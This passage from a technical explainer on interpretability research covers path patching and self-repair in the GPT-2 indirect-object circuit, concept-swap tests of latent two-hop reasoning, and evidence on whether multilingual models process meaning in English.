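2. Run the original prompt again with A's output from the changed prompt, while holding the other heads at their original outputs. Record the input that B receives.
3. Run the original prompt once more with A unchanged, but give B the recorded input and let everything after B recompute.
4. Compare the logits with those of the original run.

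If the receiver is the logits, the second run is enough. If B is an attention head, researchers can also choose which part of its input to change. The head uses queries and keys to determine where it attends, and values to determine what it copies from there. Patching only the queries tests whether A affects where B attends from the current position.

Wang and colleagues hold only the attention heads fixed, so the outputs of later feed-forward blocks can still change when a head's output changes. The "direct effect" they measure for a head therefore includes its effect on the logits through those blocks. If they had also held those blocks and the normalization fixed, the result would have matched direct logit attribution.

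### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the task that Makelov and colleagues later used, in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands someone a drink. The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely wrong one is "John", which appears twice in the sentence. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average difference of 3.56. For the changed prompts, they used the same sentences with three unrelated names.

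The researchers worked backwards from the logits and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of these, called name movers, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which may keep the model from being overconfident.

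The researchers next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". By patching paths into the name movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8, called the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position matters more. They get this information from earlier heads, which detect the repetition at the second "John".

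The position of the first "John" is not a candidate for the next word, and the S-inhibition heads did not have a large direct effect. They help produce "Mary" by changing where other heads attend, which makes them a real example of the second worked case. The name movers write the answer directly.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the full 26-head circuit with averages, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. The circuit also suggested a way to mislead the model. Adding a sentence with another mention of "Mary" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. The error rate was 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned "John" instead.

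The account is incomplete, though. A search for the strongest counterexamples found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart in logit difference. The researchers also did not explain the feed-forward blocks, although the model could not do the task when all the blocks after the first layer were removed.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads with the largest positive direct effects, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads were now writing the answer. The researchers called the eight strongest of these heads backup name movers.

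### How much later components make up for

This pattern, in which later components change their output to offset the removal of an earlier one, is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues measured it in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer's attention heads or feed-forward block with its output on other prompts, and computed every layer's direct effect before and after the replacement.

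For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, removing layer 18's attention output caused layer 20's attention heads to contribute much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. At middle depths, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Near layer 23 of 32, the size of a layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the size of the compensation.

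*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the measurements to single attention heads and ordinary text in several model families. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the first worked case, self-repair is 1.4, which is the indirect effect with its sign reversed.

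Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M, a small open model, showed no clear relationship between its direct effect on a token and the change in the logit when the researchers removed the head. A single percentage for how much the model repairs would therefore be misleading.

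### Proposed causes

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors models that can work when parts are missing. But the Chinchilla model shows self-repair although it was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it could contribute to it in GPT-2.

**Normalization.** Some self-repair needs no later component to compensate. The final normalization divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the likely answer tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. S then falls to S′, and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the result:

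change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·(change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the 2% change in scale reduces the drop in the logit from 0.50 to 0.21.

On the tokens where each head had its largest direct effects, normalization offset around 30% of the direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values. Elsewhere, they describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

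A later component may normally cancel part of what an earlier one writes, and stop when ablating the earlier one leaves nothing to cancel. McGrath and colleagues found this in late feed-forward blocks, which tended to lower the score of the most likely word and lowered it less after the ablation. At layer 23, these blocks accounted for nearly all of the compensation, while other attention layers mattered more at earlier depths.

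The first worked case shows why cancellation is hard to tell apart from a backup. The later component's contribution rises from 1.6 to 3 when a disappears, which could be described as a backup doing more or as a constant 3 that is no longer reduced by 1.4. Rushing and Nanda distinguished the two by looking at single neurons. In Pythia-160M, the last feed-forward block usually supported the right token overall. However, the neuron that repaired the most usually worked against that token, and did so less once the head was removed, which fits cancellation. A few neurons often did much of the repair, though which ones varied between prompts.

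Rushing and Nanda also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, on which each layer refines the stream's current guess at the next word. Several heads might then be able to copy the right name, and the first to do so would leave a signal that the name has been copied. If that head is removed, the signal never appears and a later head copies the name instead. Two findings support the hypothesis. Backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text even when no head has been removed, and some heads contribute less when the researchers add the head's own output to its input. But previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to have such backups, so the hypothesis probably describes only some tasks.

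McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that training occasionally breaks components and so favours networks that can work without them, but they did not test this.

### Suppressing heads across training

In the newest measurements, Dahiya and Blondin (2026, *Copying Before Suppression*) tracked three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters on the Mary-and-John task throughout training. Early in training, all three models preferred the wrong name. The smallest model's accuracy at choosing between the two names fell as low as 32%, even as its general text prediction kept improving.

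Dahiya and Blondin attribute this to two processes that develop at different times. Heads that copy the repeated name are already active at the low point, before the heads that suppress it. In the 160-million-parameter model, they traced the head whose removal did the most damage at the end of training back through earlier stages of training. "Direct projection" is how much the head's output raises or lowers the logit of "John".

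| Stage of training | Attention to the second "John" | Direct projection on "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Low point (step 2,000) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 1,000 steps later | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |

Copying the head's final weights into the early model raised the logit difference from −0.753 to 0.849, 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same change closed 68% and 41% of the gap. This is good evidence that both the head's own development and changes elsewhere in the model matter.

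In the finished models, replacing the suppressing head's output with an average lowered the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59, from the smallest model to the largest. The models still chose the right name 78%, 90% and 99% of the time. The difference between the drop of 2.66 and the projection of −6.22 doesn't measure self-repair, because the projection concerns only "John", while the logit difference also depends on "Mary", and an average output may retain some of the suppression. The remaining accuracy doesn't show that other components compensated for the replacement either, since they may already have been pushing the output towards "Mary".

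Both GPT-2 small and the Pythia model have to avoid the repeated name. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads do this indirectly, by steering the name mover heads' attention away from it, while the Pythia head directly lowers the logit for "John". The Pythia head may also act through later layers, since the replacement experiment measured only its total effect and can't rule this out.

Dahiya and Blondin also found that the effect of disrupting a representation can change sign during training. Replacing the activations at the second "John" with random vectors of the same length raised the smallest model's logit difference by 0.920 at the low point and lowered it by 4.126 at the end of training. The effect of that position on the next word depends on how later attention heads have learned to use its information.

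### Inferring importance from ablation

An ablation measures how well the model performs without a component, which can differ from how much the component contributes in the intact model. The name movers write the answer in the intact model, but ablating them barely hurts performance. Measuring the direct effect as well helps to distinguish such components from ones that contribute little.

| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely explanation | Next test |
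|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The component writes much of the answer itself | Repeat with other replacement values |
| Large | Small | Something later offsets the loss | Compare later components' direct effects before and after |
| Small | Large | The component works through later ones | Use path patching to find the receivers |
| Small | Small | The component is idle here, or other components do the same job | Remove likely duplicates together |

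Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so ablation seldom misses them even when it considerably underestimates their effects. The risk of missing a component is greater when it is only moderately important, or when the task is narrow, as it is here, and the repair can be almost complete. The risk is also greater in automated searches that remove components one after another, because each removal can change what the remaining components do.

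Some of the error comes from the ablation itself. Zero ablation tends to change the length of the residual stream vector the most, so Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding it or holding the normalization fixed. In Pythia-160M, zeroing one head's output could even raise the correct token's logit when the head had been supporting that token.

These results also weaken conclusions from ablations that had no effect. In Venkatesh's counting study, removing a late feed-forward block from Llama-3.2-1B did not correct its count. The block may not have caused the error, or later components may have compensated for its removal, and the final answers alone don't show which. The same doubt applies to removing a concept's direction, but there is less evidence about how often it matters. Rushing and Nanda, like McGrath and colleagues, measured how models replace lost contributions to the logits. McGrath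 and colleagues leave open whether models also replace lost features that later layers would have used.

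## Finding the unspoken concepts between question and answer

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model could first infer that the animal is a spider, then recall how many legs a spider has. Researchers call this a two-hop question, because the answer depends on a fact that neither the question nor the answer states. But if the model's training text often mentioned webs and eight legs together, it could have memorized that link and answered without inferring "spider". The answer is 8 either way, so a right answer doesn't show which route the model took.

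If the model does take two steps, its representation of "spider" affects the answer indirectly, through later layers that work out the number of legs.

### Turning the spider into an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests for the first step with the J-lens, which ranks words by an activation's average effect on present and later outputs. On the web-spinning question, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position and let the later layers run as usual. The top prediction changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs an ant has.

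The same method can find an unspoken decision. Another prompt described a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, with the latest outcome making the model either happy or sad. The instructions were to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch, then reply with a single letter. The prompt named both strategies, but at the final full stop the lens mainly showed words for the one that fitted the outcome, such as "repeat" after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the directions for the two strategies changed the reply from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad one. Nanda finds this example particularly convincing because he sees no other good reason for the decision to be represented at a full stop.

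In July 2026, the researchers reported a systematic test on 50 two-hop questions, each with a known intermediate concept. They swapped that concept for a random one of the same kind, and counted the swap as a success if the model's top prediction became the answer that fitted the new concept. Swaps succeeded on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and on 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded considerably less often on all three models.

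The failures on the other 30 to 46% of trials don't mean that the models used a shortcut. In a related experiment, most failures came from concepts that were only weakly present in the lens beforehand, so a coordinate swap had little to exchange. Other concepts have no J-lens vector because they take several tokens to write. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", and swapping the direction for "tch", the first token of Tchaikovsky's name, did not change the answer. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with whole-word directions from Template Lens changed it to "German".

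The researchers tested whether the model needs the J-space for these questions by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers. They spared directions for words already among the model's ten most likely outputs. With the widest band, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the same kind of removal changed most next-word predictions much less. This is good evidence that two-hop answers depend on something in the J-space, but removing ten directions at once can't show that the concept "spider" was the part that mattered.

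### Whether the swap brings the answer with it

The spider-to-ant swap could also change the answer without the model needing a second step. If the "spider" direction overlaps with "8" and the "ant" direction overlaps with "6", the swap would put part of the new answer directly into the activation.

Nanda describes a version of this for the question "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might never get from champagne to France and from France to Paris. It might work out separately that the topic is something French and that the answer should be a capital, and add the two together. Write U(Paris) for the unembedding column of "Paris", and c for a direction that means "is a capital city". Then

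U(Paris) ≈ U(France) + c

U(Beijing) ≈ U(China) + c

U(Beijing) − U(Paris) ≈ U(China) − U(France)

If the vectors for "China" and "France" differ in about the same way as those for "Beijing" and "Paris", replacing "France" with "China" in the residual stream would raise "Beijing" over "Paris" by about as much as it raises "China" over "France", without any layer looking up a capital. The experiment would look like a successful test of an intermediate step, even though the effect on the answer was direct. This explanation is less plausible for leg counts. Dogs, cats and horses have different names but the same number of legs, so the difference between the vectors for two animals is unlikely to match the difference between the vectors for their leg counts.

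If "spider" carried part of "8", swapping "8" for "6" should work at the same depth as swapping "spider" for "ant". The researchers tried both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. In successful trials, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. They conclude that the model represents and uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

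Nanda accepts this as evidence against his alternative explanation, since a general "Frenchness" should make the two swaps about equally effective in the same layers. In his own replication on Qwen, however, swapping the answer always worked better, so the champagne explanation may still be correct for that model and those questions. The timing result also comes from successful trials, so we can infer little from it about how Claude answered the questions on which the swap failed.

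### How the J-space carries the effect

All of these swaps use J-lens vectors, so they don't show whether another representation of the concept would work as well. To find out, the researchers built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, they used prompts with different clues implying the country and different questions about it. They averaged the model's activations on those prompts and subtracted the average over all the concepts. Varying the questions helps prevent the probe from encoding any single answer.

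They then split each probe into a sum of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically explained only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. On 90 two-hop questions, they swapped one part at a time and measured how often the answer changed to fit the new concept.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
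| The J-space part of the probes | 61% |
| The remainder of the probes | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

The last two rows separate direct from indirect effects, with the J-space as the mediator. Swapping the remainder changed 28% of answers when the J-space could change in response, but only 6% when it could not. Most of the remainder's effect was therefore indirect, with later layers writing the new concept into the J-space and the model then using it from there.

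The percentages need not add up, because a small push changes the top answer only when two candidates are already close. With 25 vectors available, the J-space part of a probe for China might also include vectors for likely answers, such as "Beijing", as well as the one for "China". The split is therefore better evidence of whether the effect passes through J-space than of whether the probe separates the concept from its answers.

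### Intermediate results in arithmetic

Arithmetic makes it easier to check the order of the steps, because each one has an exact result. The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. The model answered correctly without writing any steps. All three numbers were absent from the lens for about the first third of the layers, then rose together. They separated at about 71% of the model's depth, where 21 ranked first. The number 42 ranked first about eight percentage points later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

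The order in the lens could have been an artifact of the lens, so the researchers repeated the test with another method. They averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first sum had another value, subtracted the average over prompts in which it equaled 21, and added the difference at a single layer. Adding it at about 71% depth changed the answer to fit the other value, but adding it much earlier or later had no effect. Replacing 42 in the same way worked at about 79% depth, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

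Once the model has computed 42, changing 21 no longer affects the answer, which is what one would expect if the second step uses the result of the first. This is as informative as the depth at which 21 starts to matter. The evidence comes from one problem on one model, and only a sample of the layers was plotted, so the boundaries may be less sharp than they look. Nanda's team also failed to reproduce the arithmetic results on Qwen, though Nanda found the agreement between the two methods on Claude persuasive.

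### A rhyme chosen before the end of the line

An intermediate concept can also be a word the model plans to write later. The researchers gave the model "The soldier marched into the night," as the first line of a couplet. Before the model had written any of the second line, the lens showed "fight". The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead.

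A direction that only pushed the model to say "light" would explain the last word, but not the change from "coming" to "morning", because "morning" comes earlier and doesn't rhyme with "night". The planned word must have affected the choice of "morning" indirectly, through later layers that computed what could lead up to "light". The same concept then becomes the output itself.

The example is striking, but it is still a single couplet, and Nanda's team could not reproduce the rhyme experiment either.

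### Attribution graphs

A swap tests a concept that researchers already suspect the model uses. An attribution graph helps them find candidates by mapping which internal features contributed to one answer. The usual method has four steps.

1. Train a transcoder for each feed-forward block. A transcoder imitates the block with a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature has one direction that it reads from the residual stream and another that it writes to it.
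2. Put the transcoders in place of the blocks. This gives a replacement model, which produces similar results from parts that are easier to interpret. Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.
3. Run the prompt, and hold the attention weights and the normalization at the values they take on it. Each active feature's effect on later features is then linear, so researchers can calculate it by working backwards from the output.
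4. Draw the active features as nodes and their effects on one another as edges, then remove the weak edges and group similar features.

A path through the graph is a hypothesis about how the original model works, because the replacement model may get the same answer in a different way. Holding the attention weights fixed also hides the effects of heads that change where other heads attend, such as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Researchers therefore test important paths by intervening on the original model.

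*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds a simpler graph that needs no transcoders. Each J-lens vector active at a given layer and position is a node, and remainder nodes hold everything else. The researchers built this graph for Sonnet 4.5 on the same arithmetic problem, then tested the nodes with swaps.

| Swap | Answer that would fit | Result |
|---|---|---|
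| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top prediction |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top prediction |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top prediction |
| 7 → another number | 42 plus that number | More likely, but 49 stayed on top |
| 4 or 17 → another number | A different first sum | Almost no effect |

The first two rows are among the best evidence for intermediate steps in any of these experiments. The same number, 63, led to 133 when it replaced the first result and 70 when it replaced the second. If the "63" direction only pushed the model towards an answer it happened to overlap with, the answer should have been the same both times. In the third row, the model unexpectedly seems to have combined "times" and "2" into a single idea of doubling before applying it.

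The last row shows that a step missing from the graph may still have taken place. The model must have used 4 and 17 to get 21, yet swapping their J-lens coordinates had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently happened outside the J-space. Most of the influence on the answer in this graph also went through the remainder nodes.

### When both routes are active

A model can use the two-step route and the shortcut at the same time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study a question that requires getting from Dallas to the capital of its state. In the model, one path led from Dallas to Austin through a representation of Texas, and another led there directly. As in mediation analysis, "directly" means only that the path did not pass through Texas.

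Parallel routes make swaps harder to interpret. Suppose the route through Texas raises "Austin" over "Sacramento" by 2 logits and the shortcut raises it by 1, for a total gap of 3. If we swap Texas for California, and the first route now raises "Sacramento" over "Austin" by 2, the gap becomes −2 + 1 = −1 and the model answers "Sacramento". The swap succeeds even though the shortcut contributed a third of the original gap.

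If the shortcut contributes 3 instead, the logit gap starts at 5 and falls to 1. The model still answers "Austin", so the trial counts as a failure, although the swap reduces the gap by 4 in both cases. The model may therefore be using a shortcut even when the swap succeeds, or an intermediate step even when it fails. Reporting the change in logits alongside the success rate helps detect an intermediate step that a strong shortcut outweighs.

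### Shortcuts in two-hop tests

Tests that measure only accuracy need carefully chosen questions to prevent shortcuts. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to recall that she was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But it could also answer "the United States" because it associates the country with an American actress, without knowing when she was born.

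In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a test set that excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text, and removed cases where a model could have guessed the answer. They measured latent composability, roughly how often a model that knows both facts can combine them without writing out the first. The best models reached 80% when the intermediate answer was a country, but 5% when it was a year.

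This large difference suggests that combining facts is not one general ability. Larger models tended to do better, but how much size helped depended on the kind of intermediate fact. Models also combined facts much more reliably when they could write out their reasoning. Yang and colleagues could rule out many shortcuts, but not all, because nobody can search a model's training text for every possible association.

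Invented facts are a stricter test, because the model cannot have seen the answer before. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments that fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts (fine-tuning is further training on new examples). The models recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to combine two of them without writing out any steps.

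Models may still be able to take two steps internally despite this failure. Real facts appear in many contexts during a model's original training, so the model may come to represent them in a form that later layers can use. A fact learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be available only when the model answers questions like those in the fine-tuning examples. This explanation is plausible, but the failure doesn't establish it.

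More recent models do better on real facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon, so models probably haven't memorized the link. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

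These scores are hard to reconcile with the view that models can only answer two-hop questions by memorizing them. They are also far below Sonnet 4.5's nearly perfect score on Anthropic's 50 questions before any ablation. Those questions had well-known intermediate concepts with single-token names, which suit the J-lens. The swap results therefore come from fairly easy two-hop questions and may not carry over to harder ones.

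### Telling a step from a memorized association

If a model uses a concept as an intermediate step, it should be able to use the same representation to answer other questions about that concept. The researchers tested this with prompts that asked for the capital, language or continent of France. When they replaced the model's internal representation of France with that of China, in the same way each time, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. A memorized link between France and Paris would not explain why the language changed too, and a single direction is unlikely to contain every answer by chance.

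The full test covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers at normal strength. The models may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them differently from the J-lens vectors for number words. The prompts stated the concept instead of leaving the model to infer it, so the test gives evidence only for the second step of a two-hop answer.

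The two routes make different predictions about what researchers should observe.

| Observation | If the model uses the intermediate concept | If it relies on a memorized association |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Expected | Also expected |
| The concept is readable in the middle layers | Expected if the lens can express it | Possible, since the model may represent it without using it |
| Swapping the concept gives the matching new answer | Expected | Not expected, unless the swap also brings in the answer |
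| Swapping the concept works earlier than swapping the answer, then stops working | Expected | Not expected |
| The same swap works for other questions about the concept | Expected | Not expected |
| The model can answer when the subject and answer never appeared together in training | Possible | Not expected |

When the timing fits and the swap works for several questions, a matching new answer is convincing evidence that the model used the intermediate concept, because the swapped direction is then unlikely to encode the answer itself. Showing that the model skipped this step is harder. If the answer doesn't change after a swap, the model may have relied on a memorized association, but the lens may also have missed the concept, or a shortcut may have outweighed it. Researchers first need to show that the swap really changed the concept, for example by checking that it also changes the answer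 to a question that asks for the concept by name.

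## Testing whether models work in one language before writing in another

When a language model translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, it could go straight from "fleur" to 花. It could also represent the meaning first, either in a format that its languages share or in something close to English, and choose the Chinese word in later layers. The representation of a flower would then be a mediator, like the spider in a two-hop question, and its effect on the output would be indirect.

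Researchers defend three positions:

- The model's working language is English, or whichever language dominates its training text.
- The model works with concepts that belong to no particular language.
- Some of the processing is specific to the language of the prompt or the output.

### English words in the middle layers of Llama-2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues studied Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. They needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belongs to one language. Their translation prompts gave four words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word without one. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. The researchers chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations. They applied the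 logit lens at the last position in every layer and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent.

On the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it only near the end, with a spike over the last five layers. All three model sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, showed this pattern.

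Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, rather than translating into English and then into Chinese. They measured how closely the activations aligned with the columns of the unembedding. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this alignment stayed at around 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to 30% as Chinese became dominant. Most of what the middle layers hold therefore has little direct effect on the next word.

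English words can dominate the logit lens's output even when activations align only slightly more with them than with words in other languages. Suppose the activation for the concept of a flower has a dot product of 6 with the unembedding column for "flower" and 4 with the column for 花. The lens then makes the English word about seven times as likely as the Chinese one, even if no layer has translated anything into English.

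### Why a lens may favour English

A lens can only output tokens. If an activation represents a meaning that belongs to no language, some language's word for it will still rank highest, and the vocabulary and training text of most models are weighted towards English.

Tokenization explains part of the English lead in Llama-2. On the repetition task, English rose before French, German and Russian, but Chinese rose at least as fast as English. All the Chinese words in the study were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. But tokenization can't explain all of it, because English also led on the other two tasks, which used the same Chinese words.

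Switching to the tuned lens would not help, because it tends to skip ahead to the final answer and could hide an English stage. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason.

Models trained mostly on other languages make a better comparison. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, applied the logit lens to Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese. When the model processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens, so the lens isn't biased towards English in every model. But this result fits two of the three positions, because the model could be working in its dominant language, or its concepts could merely lie nearest to that language's words.

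The same study found no clear language in the middle layers of BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced across languages. The top tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Yet BLOOM's activations for an English sentence and its Chinese translation were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. The model may use a format shared between languages that the lens can't decode into tokens. Belrose and colleagues had already found that the lens works badly on BLOOM, which may also explain the result.

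Later lens studies leave the same ambiguity. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that 38.5% of the top lens words were Chinese in an audio model given only English input. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen-3 shifted towards English tokens at an earlier layer than two other models when reasoning in Japanese, but it describes logit-lens results as suggestive rather than causal.

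### Moving a concept between translation prompts

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether a model represents a concept separately from the language it is expressed in. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. They repeated this with 200 pairs of prompts.

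| Layers patched | What the model then output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle rows, the patch changed the language but not the concept, so the last position carries the output language before it carries the concept. The English words in the lens appear from about the middle layer onwards, when the last position already encodes that the answer should be in Chinese. The model may not have applied that information yet, but the English words don't show that the output language is still undetermined.

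The table alone doesn't show that the concept is independent of language, because the model might represent "book in German" as one inseparable unit and have a separate way of translating from German into each other language. To test this, Dumas and colleagues used five prompts about the same concept, with different input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and different output languages. They averaged the activations at the word to be translated and patched the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt.

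If each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

average activation = concept part + average of the five language parts

Averaging the activations preserves the concept. The model was more likely to output the right Chinese word with the average than with an activation from a single prompt. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should have been a mixture that the model couldn't translate well. Averaging over prompts with the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement, so it didn't come just from using more prompts. The researchers found the same benefit in five other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Aya 23, which was trained specifically to be multilingual.

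This is the best evidence for a shared concept space. It is also evidence of an indirect effect, because the patched word comes before the last position. But it doesn't rule out English as the working language. If the model turned German, Dutch and Spanish words into the same English-like representation, averaging would work just as well. Dumas and colleagues also used simple concepts such as books and lemons, and did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

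### Steering other languages with English

If English is the working language, interventions made in English should work well on text in other languages. Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts towards positive or negative sentiment, using the difference between the model's activations for "Good" and "Bad" or for the equivalent words in the text's language. Steering with the English pair worked about as well as steering with the Spanish or Chinese pair, and did little damage to fluency. This is expected if the model uses the same representation of sentiment for all three languages.

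Wu and colleagues also steered arithmetic with English number words. Given "4=1+", the model would normally write "3", but a direction built from "three" and "two" made it write "2" and then add "+1". This worked for over 90% of the expressions at the best steering strength. They see the added "+1" as a sign that the intervention changed the model's reasoning. The "+1" is weak evidence of this, because once "4=1+2" is in its input, the model can complete the sum regardless of what produced the "2". The change from "3" to "2" does show that a direction taken from English words can affect which digit the model writes.

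Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the strongest case that models work in English before writing in another language. They computed directions for topics such as animals from sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They then added each direction to the internal representations of one of four models as it wrote in one of these languages, and counted a success if the text was coherent and contained the target word. English directions generally worked best, better than directions from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the representation space were universal across languages, directions from every language should work equally well.

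The English direction may work better simply because these models have seen far more English than Dutch, so English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share. Dumas and colleagues found that averaging across languages improves translation, which makes this explanation more plausible. One could test it by comparing the English direction with an average of the directions from the other languages. If the average worked as well, the advantage of English would probably come from less noise rather than a special role in the computation.

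Schut and colleagues found that the directions for a given topic were quite similar across languages but also had a language-specific part. They also blended the activations for "the capital of Canada" in English and in another language. Accuracy stayed roughly between the accuracies for the two languages, while the language of the answer could change. This is consistent with the models representing a fact in a form shared across languages and representing the language separately, although they tended to answer in English.

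### An antonym in Chinese

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes asking a Claude model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), and in the middle layers the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long").

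Changing the directions for the English words changed the Chinese output, so those directions had a causal effect on it. But the result doesn't establish that the model worked out the answer in English. A language-independent direction for bigness would tend to promote both "big" and 大, so the J-lens vectors for the two words could overlap. Swapping the English vectors would then also change part of the Chinese answer. The researchers could test this by swapping 大 for 长 instead and comparing the depths at which the two swaps work, as they did for two-hop questions.

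The lens also showed the word "Chinese", which the researchers take as a sign that the model keeps track of the language it should translate its answer into. This interpretation calls for caution because when they swapped the language's name in their experiment with Spanish passages, the model still continued the text in the same language.

### Recalling facts in another language

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, tested which parts of recalling a fact depend on language. They copied the last token's activation from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. Two of the models they tested, XGLM and EuroLLM, share Llama's general design but were each trained on about 30 languages.

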